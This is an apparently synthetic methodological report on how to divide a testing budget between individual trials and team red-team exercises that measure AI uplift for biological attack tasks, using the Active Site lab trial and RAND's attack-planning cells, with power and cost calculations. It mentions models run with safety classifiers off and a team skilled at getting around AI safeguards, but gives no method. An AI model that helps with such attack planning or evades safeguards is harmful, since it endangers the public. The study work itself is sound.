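# Individual Trials or Team Exercises: Dividing AI Uplift Testing When the Attacker Type Is Unknown

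## Individual trials, team exercises and the choice between them

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task when they have access to an AI model. AI developers and governments worry that a model might help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, so they run these studies on tasks that stand in for parts of an attack, such as laboratory work or writing a plan. A tester with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on people working alone, who resemble a lone attacker, and how much to spend on teams, which resemble a group that divides the work among its members. The tester has to decide this without knowing which kind of attacker will come.

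AI may also help lone attackers and groups by different amounts. A chatbot could give a lone attacker some of the advice that a group gets from its own members, while a group may have the money and people to act on advice that a lone attacker could not use. A test result for one type of attacker is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Uplift and the control arm

Uplift is the improvement in a person's or team's performance that comes from access to an AI model, compared with the internet alone. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shift in performance relative to a counterfactual, meaning how the same people would have done without the model. Because one person can't make a first attempt both with and without AI, researchers randomly assign participants to arms, the conditions being compared, so that the arms differ only by chance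 at the start. One arm gets AI and the internet. The control arm gets only the internet, so that information a search engine would have found doesn't count as uplift. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also defines uplift relative to existing tools such as internet search. The measured effect can be zero or negative, which is why Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer.

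A tester can express uplift as a difference or a ratio. If 20% of the control arm succeeds and 40% of the AI arm does, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of two. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks with different scoring. The ratio becomes infinite when nobody in the control arm succeeds, and they would treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has put a new capability within reach. This warning is unreliable in a small study. For example, if each of five control teams has a 20% chance of success, all five will fail about one time in three.

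The same framework adds a third condition, in which the AI model attempts the task without a human. This shows whether the participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

### The two designs

In an individual trial, each participant works alone and is randomly assigned to work with or without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, run by the research group Active Site, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a set of laboratory tasks. The control arm could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. Assessors judged success without knowing which arm a sample came from.

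In a team exercise, small teams play attackers, and either everyone on a team has AI access or no one does. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, a US research institute. The main part of the exercise had twelve three-person teams, which RAND calls "cells". Four cells had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models. Each cell wrote an attack plan, and experts scored its feasibility on a nine-point scale.

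These two studies differ in much more than team size. Active Site tested novices in the lab with models from 2025, whereas RAND tested researchers from mixed backgrounds on written plans with models from 2023. Comparing their results therefore can't show how teamwork affects uplift. To isolate that effect, a tester would have to give the same task and the same model to individuals and to teams. The framework of Vaccaro and colleagues would allow this, since either can be the unit under test.

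### Why the unit matters

Thirty people give thirty results if they work alone but only ten if they work in teams of three, because each team produces one plan and receives one score. Splitting a team between arms would not solve this, because a member with AI access would share the AI's answers with the others. Paskov and colleagues count this kind of spillover among the threats to a study's validity. Whole teams are therefore randomly assigned to arms, which makes the team the unit of randomization.

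Scoring each member separately recovers only part of the loss. Teammates learn from each other and make the same mistakes, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If ρ is the correlation between teammates' scores, *n* people in teams of *m* provide roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent results. For thirty people in teams of three, that is fifteen results if the correlation is 0.5 and ten, the number of teams, if it is 1.

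A study with fewer results has less power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the study would detect with that power. When the outcome is success or failure, power and the minimum detectable effect also depend on the baseline success rate, which is the share of participants or teams that succeed without AI.

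Suppose a study has 150 recruits, half of them with AI, and the success rate without AI is 20%. If all 150 work alone, the standard formula for comparing two percentages (two-sided, at the 5% level) gives a minimum detectable effect of about 21 points, so AI would have to raise the success rate to 41%. If they work in fifty teams of three with the same baseline, the minimum detectable effect is about 38 points, so AI would have to raise the rate to 58%. The team exercise would miss a true rise to 41% nearly two times in three.

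The 150 recruits are a realistic number. Paskov and colleagues discussed sixteen uplift studies, some in fields such as medicine and software engineering, with the researchers who ran them. The median study had 110 participants. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial of hacking skills with 157 participants, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

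A low baseline makes proportional gains hard to detect. Detecting a doubling from 20% to 40% takes about 80 results in each arm, while a doubling from 5% to 10% takes about 435. A very high baseline is also a problem, because it leaves AI little room to help. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions a laboratory pilot with eight people in which everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The company saw no uplift and drew no strong conclusion. On an easy task, teams may reach this ceiling sooner than individuals because their members can pool their knowledge.

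A graded score gives more information than a pass or a fail, which is a good reason to use one when there are few teams. But scores also vary between teams for reasons other than AI access, and this variation can hide a real effect. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the members' backgrounds, skills and approach likely produced much more variation than AI access did.

### What the results decide

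Developers use uplift results to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a capability level at which the company has said in advance that stronger safeguards are due. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use them. Anthropic responds with protections it calls ASL-3, which include automatic filters on dangerous requests and answers, controls on who may bypass the filters, and tighter security. A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top programs, could use it in place of a world-leading specialist. For this second threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least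 as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and it recommends that the whole industry build defenses that even well-staffed attackers could not reliably get around.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, covers models that could give "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. The threshold does not specify how many novices work together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimize the risks of a model that reaches High before deploying it, and requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches the higher "Critical" level.

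The choice of unit partly determines which of these questions a tester can answer. An individual trial with novices bears directly on OpenAI's High level and on the "individuals" in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. It provides little evidence about a threshold for a funded team of trained scientists, so a tester who paid only for individual trials would have to extrapolate. The thresholds also change, and a study designed closely around one company's wording could be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons in May, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework.

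When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on ASL-3 protections because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. Under a rule like that, a study that finds no significant effect can still be useful, but only if it would probably have detected a worrying one. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so studies should aim for 95% power at the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. In the example above, detecting a rise from 20% to 41% would then take about 122 people per arm instead of about 75. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to follow a null result with an equivalence test, which small team exercises will rarely pass. The test checks whether the data confine the effect to a range agreed beforehand to be tolerable.

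### What moves the split

The division of the budget depends on five inputs: the attacker mix, the harm, the expected uplift, the cost and the power.

The attacker mix is the expected split of future attempts between lone attackers and groups. A larger share for lone attackers favors spending more on individual trials and less on team exercises, but differences in harm can reverse that. Each type's risk weight is its share of attempts multiplied by the harm expected if an attempt succeeds, scaled so that the two weights sum to one. If lone attackers make 80% of attempts but a successful attack by a group does ten times as much damage, groups carry about 71% of the risk weight. A tester who looked only at the number of attempts would spend most of the money on individual trials, when the risk weights favor team exercises.

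Higher expected uplift does not always justify more testing. A test should be judged by its value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from having the result before making it. That value is greatest where uplift could plausibly fall on either side of the level at which the developer would act. If a company already intends to keep its strongest filters on against novices, one more trial showing that AI helps novices would change little, and the money may be better spent testing teams, about which the company is still unsure. If everyone already agrees that AI adds almost nothing to a skilled group, the money may be better spent on novices.

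Higher costs for one design usually shift spending toward the other. A three-person team needs at least three people's time for a single result. If the question concerns experts, recruitment is also harder, as METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, warns in a post on the lessons of the Active Site trial. METR also reports there that most of the trial's costs were fixed. Fixed costs are a reason to avoid small allocations, because a tester who gives a tenth of the budget to a second design may spend it all on setup and have nothing left for participants.

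Statistical power can justify either splitting the budget or funding only one design. The minimum detectable effect shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of results, so halving it takes about four times as many. Once an individual trial is large enough to detect the effect that would change a safeguard, more participants add little, and extra money is better spent on team exercises. But a handful of teams can detect only very large effects. If the budget cannot cover enough teams, an even split may produce two studies that are each too weak to change a decision, when the same money could have funded one adequate study.

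## What an individual trial costs and what it can detect

The trial that Hong and colleagues ran at Active Site in the summer of 2025 is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Its plan, results and total cost are public, so a tester can use it to estimate what another individual trial would cost and what it could detect. The trial cost $1.9 million and could not reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success, mainly because far fewer participants succeeded than the planners had expected.

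### The Active Site trial

Active Site recruited 153 adults in the Boston area. About four in five were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours per person. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off.

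Participants attempted five tasks: a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, three core tasks, and an exercise in measuring genetic material. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods, materials and equipment themselves.

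Active Site took steps to make sure participants worked alone. The two arms used separate spaces, the study laptops blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both arms before the assessors saw them. In exit surveys, four people in the control arm admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. Another 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because removing them could have made the arms less comparable.

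The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) succeeded. The table gives the success rates and one-sided *P* values from the trial. A one-sided *P* value is the probability of a result at least this favorable to AI if AI had no effect. The last column is calculated with the sample-size formula explained below.

| Outcome | Internet only | AI plus internet | *P* | People per arm needed to detect a doubling of the odds |
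|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 | about 315 |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 0.329 | about 185 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 | about 110 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.752 | about 140 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.192 | about 195 |
| Measuring genetic material | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.290 | about 315 |

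The AI arm did better on four of the five single tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in success at growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI arm also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 80% of the AI arm succeeded at growing cells against 63% of the control arm, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because having AI could affect attendance, so the regular attenders in the two arms may differ in other ways. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks.

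### Why the trial had little power

Starting from pilot simulations, the planners expected 53% of the control arm to succeed at growing cells, 58.5% at assembling DNA and 42% at producing a virus. If success at each task were independent, about 13% of people would succeed at all three. The planners assumed that people who did well at growing cells would also tend to do well at producing a virus, which raised the figure to 18.8%. They expected 40.4% of the AI arm to succeed at all three.

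A standard formula turns two expected success rates into the number of people that each arm needs:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the baseline success rate and *p*₂ is the rate with AI. The tester's accepted false-alarm rate determines *z*<sub>α</sub>, which is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The desired power determines *z*<sub>β</sub>, which is 0.842 for 80% power and 1.282 for 90%. Active Site used a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase in the success rate. A two-sided test can also detect a decrease, but it uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 and therefore needs more people.

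With the planned rates and 90% power, the formula gives 72 people per arm. A slightly longer version in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 75, the number in Active Site's plan.

The assumptions failed on two of the three core tasks. In the control arm, 55% succeeded at growing cells, much as planned, but only 18% succeeded at assembling DNA and 12% at producing a virus. The baseline success rate for all three was therefore 6.6% instead of the assumed 18.8%. At that baseline, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

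The same formula shows how large the trial should have been. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a rate of 6.6% means odds of 0.066 / 0.934, or 0.0707. Doubling them gives 0.1413, which corresponds to a success rate of 12.4%. For 80% power with a one-sided test:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0616 + 0.1085) / (0.0578)² ≈ 315

That is 630 people in total, about four times as many as Active Site recruited. Stricter standards would require more. A two-sided test would need about 400 people per arm. Reaching the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would take about 550 per arm, even with a one-sided test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the threshold for novel claims at *P* < 0.005, which would take about 680 per arm for a two-sided test with 80% power. Only three of the sixteen studies that Paskov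 and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants in total.

With its 153 participants, the trial had a minimum detectable effect of about 13 percentage points, a rise from 6.6% to 20%. Whether this is good enough depends on how large an effect would worry a developer, and on whether the developer measures it as a difference or a ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the arms ran from 9.9 points in favor of the internet to 6.9 points in favor of AI. The trial therefore ruled out the 22-point gain it was designed to find, and a developer who had decided in advance to tolerate gains of up to 10 points could be reassured. But the interval for the ratio of the success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so a developer worried about a doubling would have learned little. For mass-casualty attacks the ratio may be the better measure, because doubling a small chance of success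 also doubles the expected harm.

Forecasters shared the planners' optimism. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. If the planners had put the superforecasters' figures into the formula and still aimed for 90% power, they would have needed about 280 people per arm. Such a survey costs far less than a laboratory trial, and a tester could run it before fixing the sample size.

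Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a larger pilot would also have helped. Suppose that 40 people with only the internet had first tried the full eight weeks. The chance that three or fewer would succeed is about 73% at the true success rate of 6.6%, but it would have been only 4% if the rate had been the planned 18.8%. The pilot would probably have exposed the overestimate, but it would have added months to the project and used up a good part of the budget.

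### Getting more from the same participants

Nine people completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result. Outcomes with success rates nearer 50% are more informative. Detecting a doubling of the odds takes about 110 people per arm for growing cells and 315 for the full sequence (last column of the table).

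One way to get such outcomes is to record partial progress. Active Site set an easier milestone for each task in advance. More of the AI arm reached the milestone for growing cells (75% against 65%), assembling DNA (29% against 24%) and measuring genetic material (18% against 9%). For producing a virus, 13% of each arm reached it. None of these differences was significant either.

Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks that followed the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than a lead in 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because a person who never starts a task fails all of its steps. A better analysis scores each person by the furthest step reached. On that measure, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

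Partial progress on a task is a weaker proxy for an attack than completing the task. In the DNA task, the AI arm led at every step except the last, which matters most to an attacker. Intermediate steps can also be harder to score. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that of 56 people recorded as having requested the right materials, only 33 later used the right ones.

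Analyzing tasks together is another way to get more information from the same participants. There were 279 successes across all five tasks, compared with nine completions of the core sequence. Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model, which starts from loose assumptions about the size of an effect and updates them with the data. The model shared information across tasks, so estimates for tasks with few successes drew on the rest. It also allowed for differences in skill, because five successes by one capable person are not five independent results.

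Under the model, AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

The second interval is much narrower than the original, which ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site would have needed roughly four times as many participants to narrow it as much by recruitment alone. But some of the gain comes from the model's assumptions, especially that AI affects the different tasks in similar ways. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. And even the narrower interval includes both no effect and a doubling, so a developer whose threshold was a doubling still couldn't tell whether the effect had reached it. Testers planning a new trial could specify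 the pooled analysis and the graded outcomes in advance, so that no one would suspect them of picking whichever analysis looked best.

### Money, staff and time

Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million. That is about $12,400 per participant, or $80 for each hour of laboratory time offered. These averages are a poor guide to the price of a larger trial because most of the costs were fixed. For example, Righetti says that once a trial has its participants, giving them another AI model is straightforward. Adding participants is harder because each needs pay, materials and a place to work.

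As a rough estimate, 156 hours at an assumed wage of $20 an hour cost about $3,100 per person. Paying another 477 people to reach the 630 that the formula requires would add about $1.5 million, bringing the total to at least $3.4 million. If costs instead rose in proportion to the number of participants, the total would be about $7.8 million. A trial able to detect a doubling of the odds of success on the full sequence would therefore probably cost two to four times as much as the original, unless its designers could raise the baseline success rate by allowing more time.

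For comparison, Righetti estimates that two biology benchmarks, which are sets of questions that AI models answer without human participants, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, which they can't do with a trial, but he points out that models now beat most benchmarks within months. He gives no figure for individual studies done entirely on computers. These should cost less per person because they need no laboratory, and they can be small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 10 people for its written and multiple-choice tasks and 47 for its coding tasks. Computer-only studies also leave out the hands-on work that stopped most of Active Site's participants.

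Righetti thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people good at running operations, rather than a shortage of money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, including designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting. His METR post also advertises jobs at Active Site, so he had a reason to stress the point, but a year of preparation for eight weeks of data supports his view. More money could eventually train or attract more staff, but not within one testing cycle. If the same few people would have to run both the individual trials and the team exercises, a tester should divide their time between the two as carefully as it divides the money.

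The delay also makes the results less current. Four new frontier models came out while the trial ran, and companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti therefore suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests companies apply to each model in between. He limits this proposal to releases a company can largely reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts.

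Even an underpowered trial can change people's minds. When Parry and colleagues told 65 of their forecasters the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a modest return on $1.9 million if only the forecasts changed, but a good one if a developer or government was close to making a decision that depended on them.

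### The Los Alamos pilot and the case for small studies

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had internet access (the control arm), and the other five had internet access and OpenAI's o1 model (the AI arm). On the first attempt, one person in the control arm and three in the AI arm finished. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three and four, respectively, and a laboratory test confirmed the intended product for two people in the control arm and three in the AI arm. An expert helped participants in both arms when they got stuck, so the control arm probably did better than five unaided novices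 would have.

The researchers conclude that it "does not make sense" to seek statistical power in uplift studies. They argue that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much, that success is too hard to measure, and that regulators do not currently need a single go or no-go answer. They would rather see detailed records of how participants use the AI and what mistakes they make at each stage.

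Small studies can reveal mechanisms that success rates don't show. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video told volunteers to press red buttons on equipment that had none. Ten people are enough to show that this happens, and it suggested a possible safeguard, in which models refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment. Records of what models tell participants are useful in large trials too. At Active Site, the chat transcripts showed that models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, which helps explain why the AI arm did no better at assembling DNA. But findings about mechanisms go out of date just as success rates do. The red-button problem seemed to disappear when the Los Alamos team switched to o1.

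The case against statistical power is less convincing. Variation between people is a reason to randomize more of them, since differences in aptitude and motivation tend to even out between larger arms. Measurement is difficult but possible, as Active Site's blinded scoring showed. Developers face something close to a go or no-go decision when they judge whether a model has crossed a threshold for stronger safeguards, and they can't learn from a list of observed mistakes whether AI raised the chance of success by a tenth or tripled it.

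Romero-Severson and colleagues' rule of thumb for sample size is that the AI arm should have about 1/p people, where p is the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failed attempt. If p is 1%, the arm needs at least 100 people, because the aim is to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. The link between the two probabilities is unclear, since an attacker's persistence is a poor guide to how often AI leads to success. A sample of 100 is also too small to catch such rare successes reliably. It gives only a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and a 95% chance takes about 300 people. Without a large control arm, the researchers still couldn't tell whether AI had caused a success.

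Their advice on choosing tasks is more useful. They recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, which leaves room for uplift. This works if AI produces a large gain in percentage points, since detecting a rise from 1% to 21% takes about 27 people per arm, compared with 74 for a rise from 40% to 60%. But it works badly if AI only doubles a tiny success rate, as the Active Site figures show. They also recommend dividing the procedure into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. At Active Site, only people who had succeeded at growing cells could try to produce a virus. Giving everyone else ready-made cells would have produced more data on the later task from the same participants.

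*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends both adequate power and data on mechanisms, and puts more weight on the estimated size of an effect than on whether it is statistically significant. When resources allow only a small sample, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety tests, recommends stating clearly what the study has the power to show. With five people per arm, a one-sided exact test at the 5% level reaches significance only if at least four more people succeed with AI than without it. If AI tripled the success rate from 20% to 60%, a study of that size would detect the effect about one time in seven.

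## What a team exercise costs and what it can detect

The main public evidence on team exercises is still RAND's study of biological attack planning. It tested AI models from the summer of 2023, so its result is a poor guide to current models. But its scores still show how much plans vary from team to team, which determines how many teams a tester needs. RAND's main comparison used 36 people for up to 80 hours each, and it could reliably detect only a change of about a point and a half on a nine-point scale.

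### The RAND exercise

Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, each with its own attackers, aims, location and resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region, and a private military company. For each scenario, one three-person team had only the internet, a second had the internet and an AI model, and a third had the internet and a different AI model. RAND did not name the models, calling them LLM A and LLM B. Both had safeguards against misuse, and refusals slowed some teams down.

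Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to working with AI models. It also added three teams, all with AI, to one scenario. Two of them, the "crimson" cells, had operational experience but knew little about biology or AI. The third, the "black" cell, was highly experienced with AI models but had no background in biology or operations. The fifteen teams had 45 researchers in total, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

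Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, then met for two days. For each plan, the judge with the lowest score explained that score first, and the judge with the highest score went second. After the discussion, everyone gave a final score. Because an attack needs both its biology and its operations to work, a plan's overall viability score was the geometric mean of its scores for the two parts, which is the square root of their product. Scores of 5 and 1 give 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.0.

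| Scenario | Internet only | Internet plus LLM A | Internet plus LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, the eight AI teams scored 0.22 points lower than the four internet-only teams (*P* = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan scored near 7, where RAND's "satisfactory" range begins.

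Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of 2023 could not help with planning a biological attack. The chat records and the low scores in both arms support this better than the comparison between the arms, which could easily miss a modest benefit with only twelve teams.

### What twelve teams could detect

According to Mouton and colleagues, the sample was large enough to detect a change of about 1.0 point. This seems too optimistic given the published scores. The calculations below use those scores but are not RAND's.

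The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, was 0.583 for the internet-only teams and 0.995 for the AI teams. The standard error of the difference between the arms, a measure of how far chance is likely to push it, is then:

√(0.583² / 4 + 0.995² / 8) ≈ 0.457

With so few teams, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.25 standard errors in each direction, so the interval for the effect of AI runs from about −1.25 to +0.8 points. Even an effect at the top of that range would have raised the average plan's score only from 3.5 to 4.3. The exercise could therefore rule out that these models turned typical plans into satisfactory ones, but it could not rule out a smaller improvement.

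The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 1.4 points, or 1.7 under the usual planning assumption that scores vary equally in both arms. RAND's figure of 1.0 is close to the smallest *observed* difference that would have been significant. But a true effect of one point would produce an observed difference below one point about half the time, so the exercise had at best an even chance of detecting it.

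To find out how many teams a better exercise would need, a tester can use the formula for comparing two averages. Here *s* is the standard deviation within each arm, *d* is the effect to detect, and the extra 1 is a correction for small samples:

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × *s*² / *d*² + 1

Pooling the two arms gives a standard deviation of 0.89. For an effect of one point, *n* is about 13.5, so each arm needs 13 or 14 teams. Fourteen per arm means 28 teams, 84 people and up to 6,720 hours of work, compared with 2,880 hours for RAND's twelve main teams. Detecting half a point would take about 51 teams per arm, or 306 people working up to 24,480 hours, slightly more than the laboratory time Active Site offered its 153 participants.

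These numbers depend heavily on a standard deviation estimated from twelve plans. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.6, so the exercise might need as few as 7 teams per arm or as many as 40 to detect one point. A tester should treat 14 teams per arm as a starting point and leave room in the budget to add more if a pilot shows more variation.

Team exercises can't realistically detect very small effects. Mouton and colleagues suggest that a sample ten times larger could have detected the difference of 0.22 points, but even 120 teams would have had at most about a one-in-three chance of doing so. The formula gives roughly 250 teams per arm for 80% power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers have no better estimate, which would be about a third of a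 point here. Detecting an effect of that size at the paper's strict threshold of *P* < 0.005 would take about 170 to 300 teams per arm. A more realistic sample is 110 participants, the median for the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, which would make 36 teams and could detect a difference of about 0.9 points.

RAND did not publish the cost of its exercise. If professional researchers cost $100 an hour, a team of three people working 80 hours each would cost $24,000, and 28 teams would cost about $670,000. One person working 80 hours would cost $8,000. The tester also has to pay for scenarios, secure computing and judges. RAND's judges discussed fourteen plans in two days, so 28 plans would take about four days at that pace. To save time, RAND suggests discussing only the plans on which judges strongly disagree, because its judges mostly agreed from the start and changed their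 scores only modestly.

### Why the scores varied so much

The scenario with the extra teams best supports Mouton and colleagues' view that a team's composition mattered more than its access to AI. Three teams there had the same AI model and task, but the crimson cell scored 1.25, the regular team 3.24 and the black cell 5.24. The spread was about four points, while the average difference between the AI and internet-only teams was 0.22.

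These were single teams, though, and the black cell started late. RAND also had only four experts score its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would put the black cell's score at about 4.7, still well above the other teams in its scenario but no longer the highest in the exercise.

The black cell's success also shows how hard it is to predict which teams will do well. The cell lacked two of the three kinds of experience that RAND wanted on every regular team, and its skill at getting around AI safeguards did not affect the result. RAND attributed its high biology score mainly to careful reading of published research. Matching teams only by their members' qualifications would not have accounted for this.

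Members of the regular teams also had different deadlines and put in different amounts of time, and some teams interpreted their goals less ambitiously than others. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and it received the lowest score of the four control teams. When an arm has only four teams, one uncooperative team can change the result considerably. Without that scenario, the AI teams' average deficit would have been 0.57 points instead of 0.22.

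### Making the comparison more precise

The simplest remedy is to standardize the teams. A tester can fix the roles, require the same number of hours from everyone and give all participants the same training in using AI. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends measuring people's AI skills, subject knowledge and performance on a baseline task before random assignment. A tester could use those scores to build teams of similar ability. A short reading and planning task might have revealed the black cell's diligence, which would not show on a résumé.

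The tester can go further by matching, which means pairing the teams that look most alike and randomly giving AI to one team in each pair. If the scores of paired teams have a correlation of 0.5, matching halves the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the estimated difference between teams with and without AI. Matching on traits that don't predict performance slightly reduces power.

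Comparing teams within each scenario removes the effect of differences in scenario difficulty. About half of the variation among RAND's twelve scores was between scenarios. Removing this variation lowers the standard deviation from 0.89 to 0.76 and the minimum detectable effect from 1.7 to 1.5 points. The improvement is small because twelve teams are too few to estimate four scenario averages and the effect of AI precisely. A larger exercise would gain more if every scenario had teams in both arms.

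A tester can also have each team write a first draft before any team gets AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights that used a version of this design. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Each of the study's 527 "red teams" was one person writing a plan alone, playing a lone attacker in most scenarios. One group planned for six hours with only the internet, then spent four hours on a second day revising the plans with AI. Comparing each plan with its earlier version cancels out lasting differences in skill.

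No group in the design revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day could come from the four extra hours. A team exercise could avoid this problem by having every team write a first draft with the internet, then giving AI to a random half of the teams for the revision. If first and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first-draft score removes about half of the variance in final scores.

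The table shows estimates of how many teams each approach needs for 80% power. The correlations in the last two rows are assumptions that a pilot would have to check.

| Design | Teams per arm to detect one point | Teams per arm to detect half a point |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison of the two arms | 14 (84 people in total) | 51 (306 people) |
| Comparison within scenarios | 11 (66 people) | 37 (222 people) |
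| Matched pairs of teams, correlation 0.5 | 9 (54 people) | 27 (162 people) |
| Adjustment for a first draft, correlation 0.7 | 8 (48 people) | 27 (162 people) |

The first-draft design needs the fewest teams, but judges have to score two plans from each. It also measures only how well AI improves an existing plan, not how well it helps create one. Gupta and colleagues found that these two effects went in opposite directions for at least one type of weapon. A developer worried about groups starting from nothing should therefore prefer matching or within-scenario comparisons, even though they require a few more teams.

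Mouton and colleagues also propose giving all teams background information or an initial idea for the plan. This would save hours and make the plans easier to compare. But it would also hide any benefit AI provides at the start of planning, and RAND itself warns against designing tests too closely around predicted threats. It seems safer to standardize people and hours than the plans.

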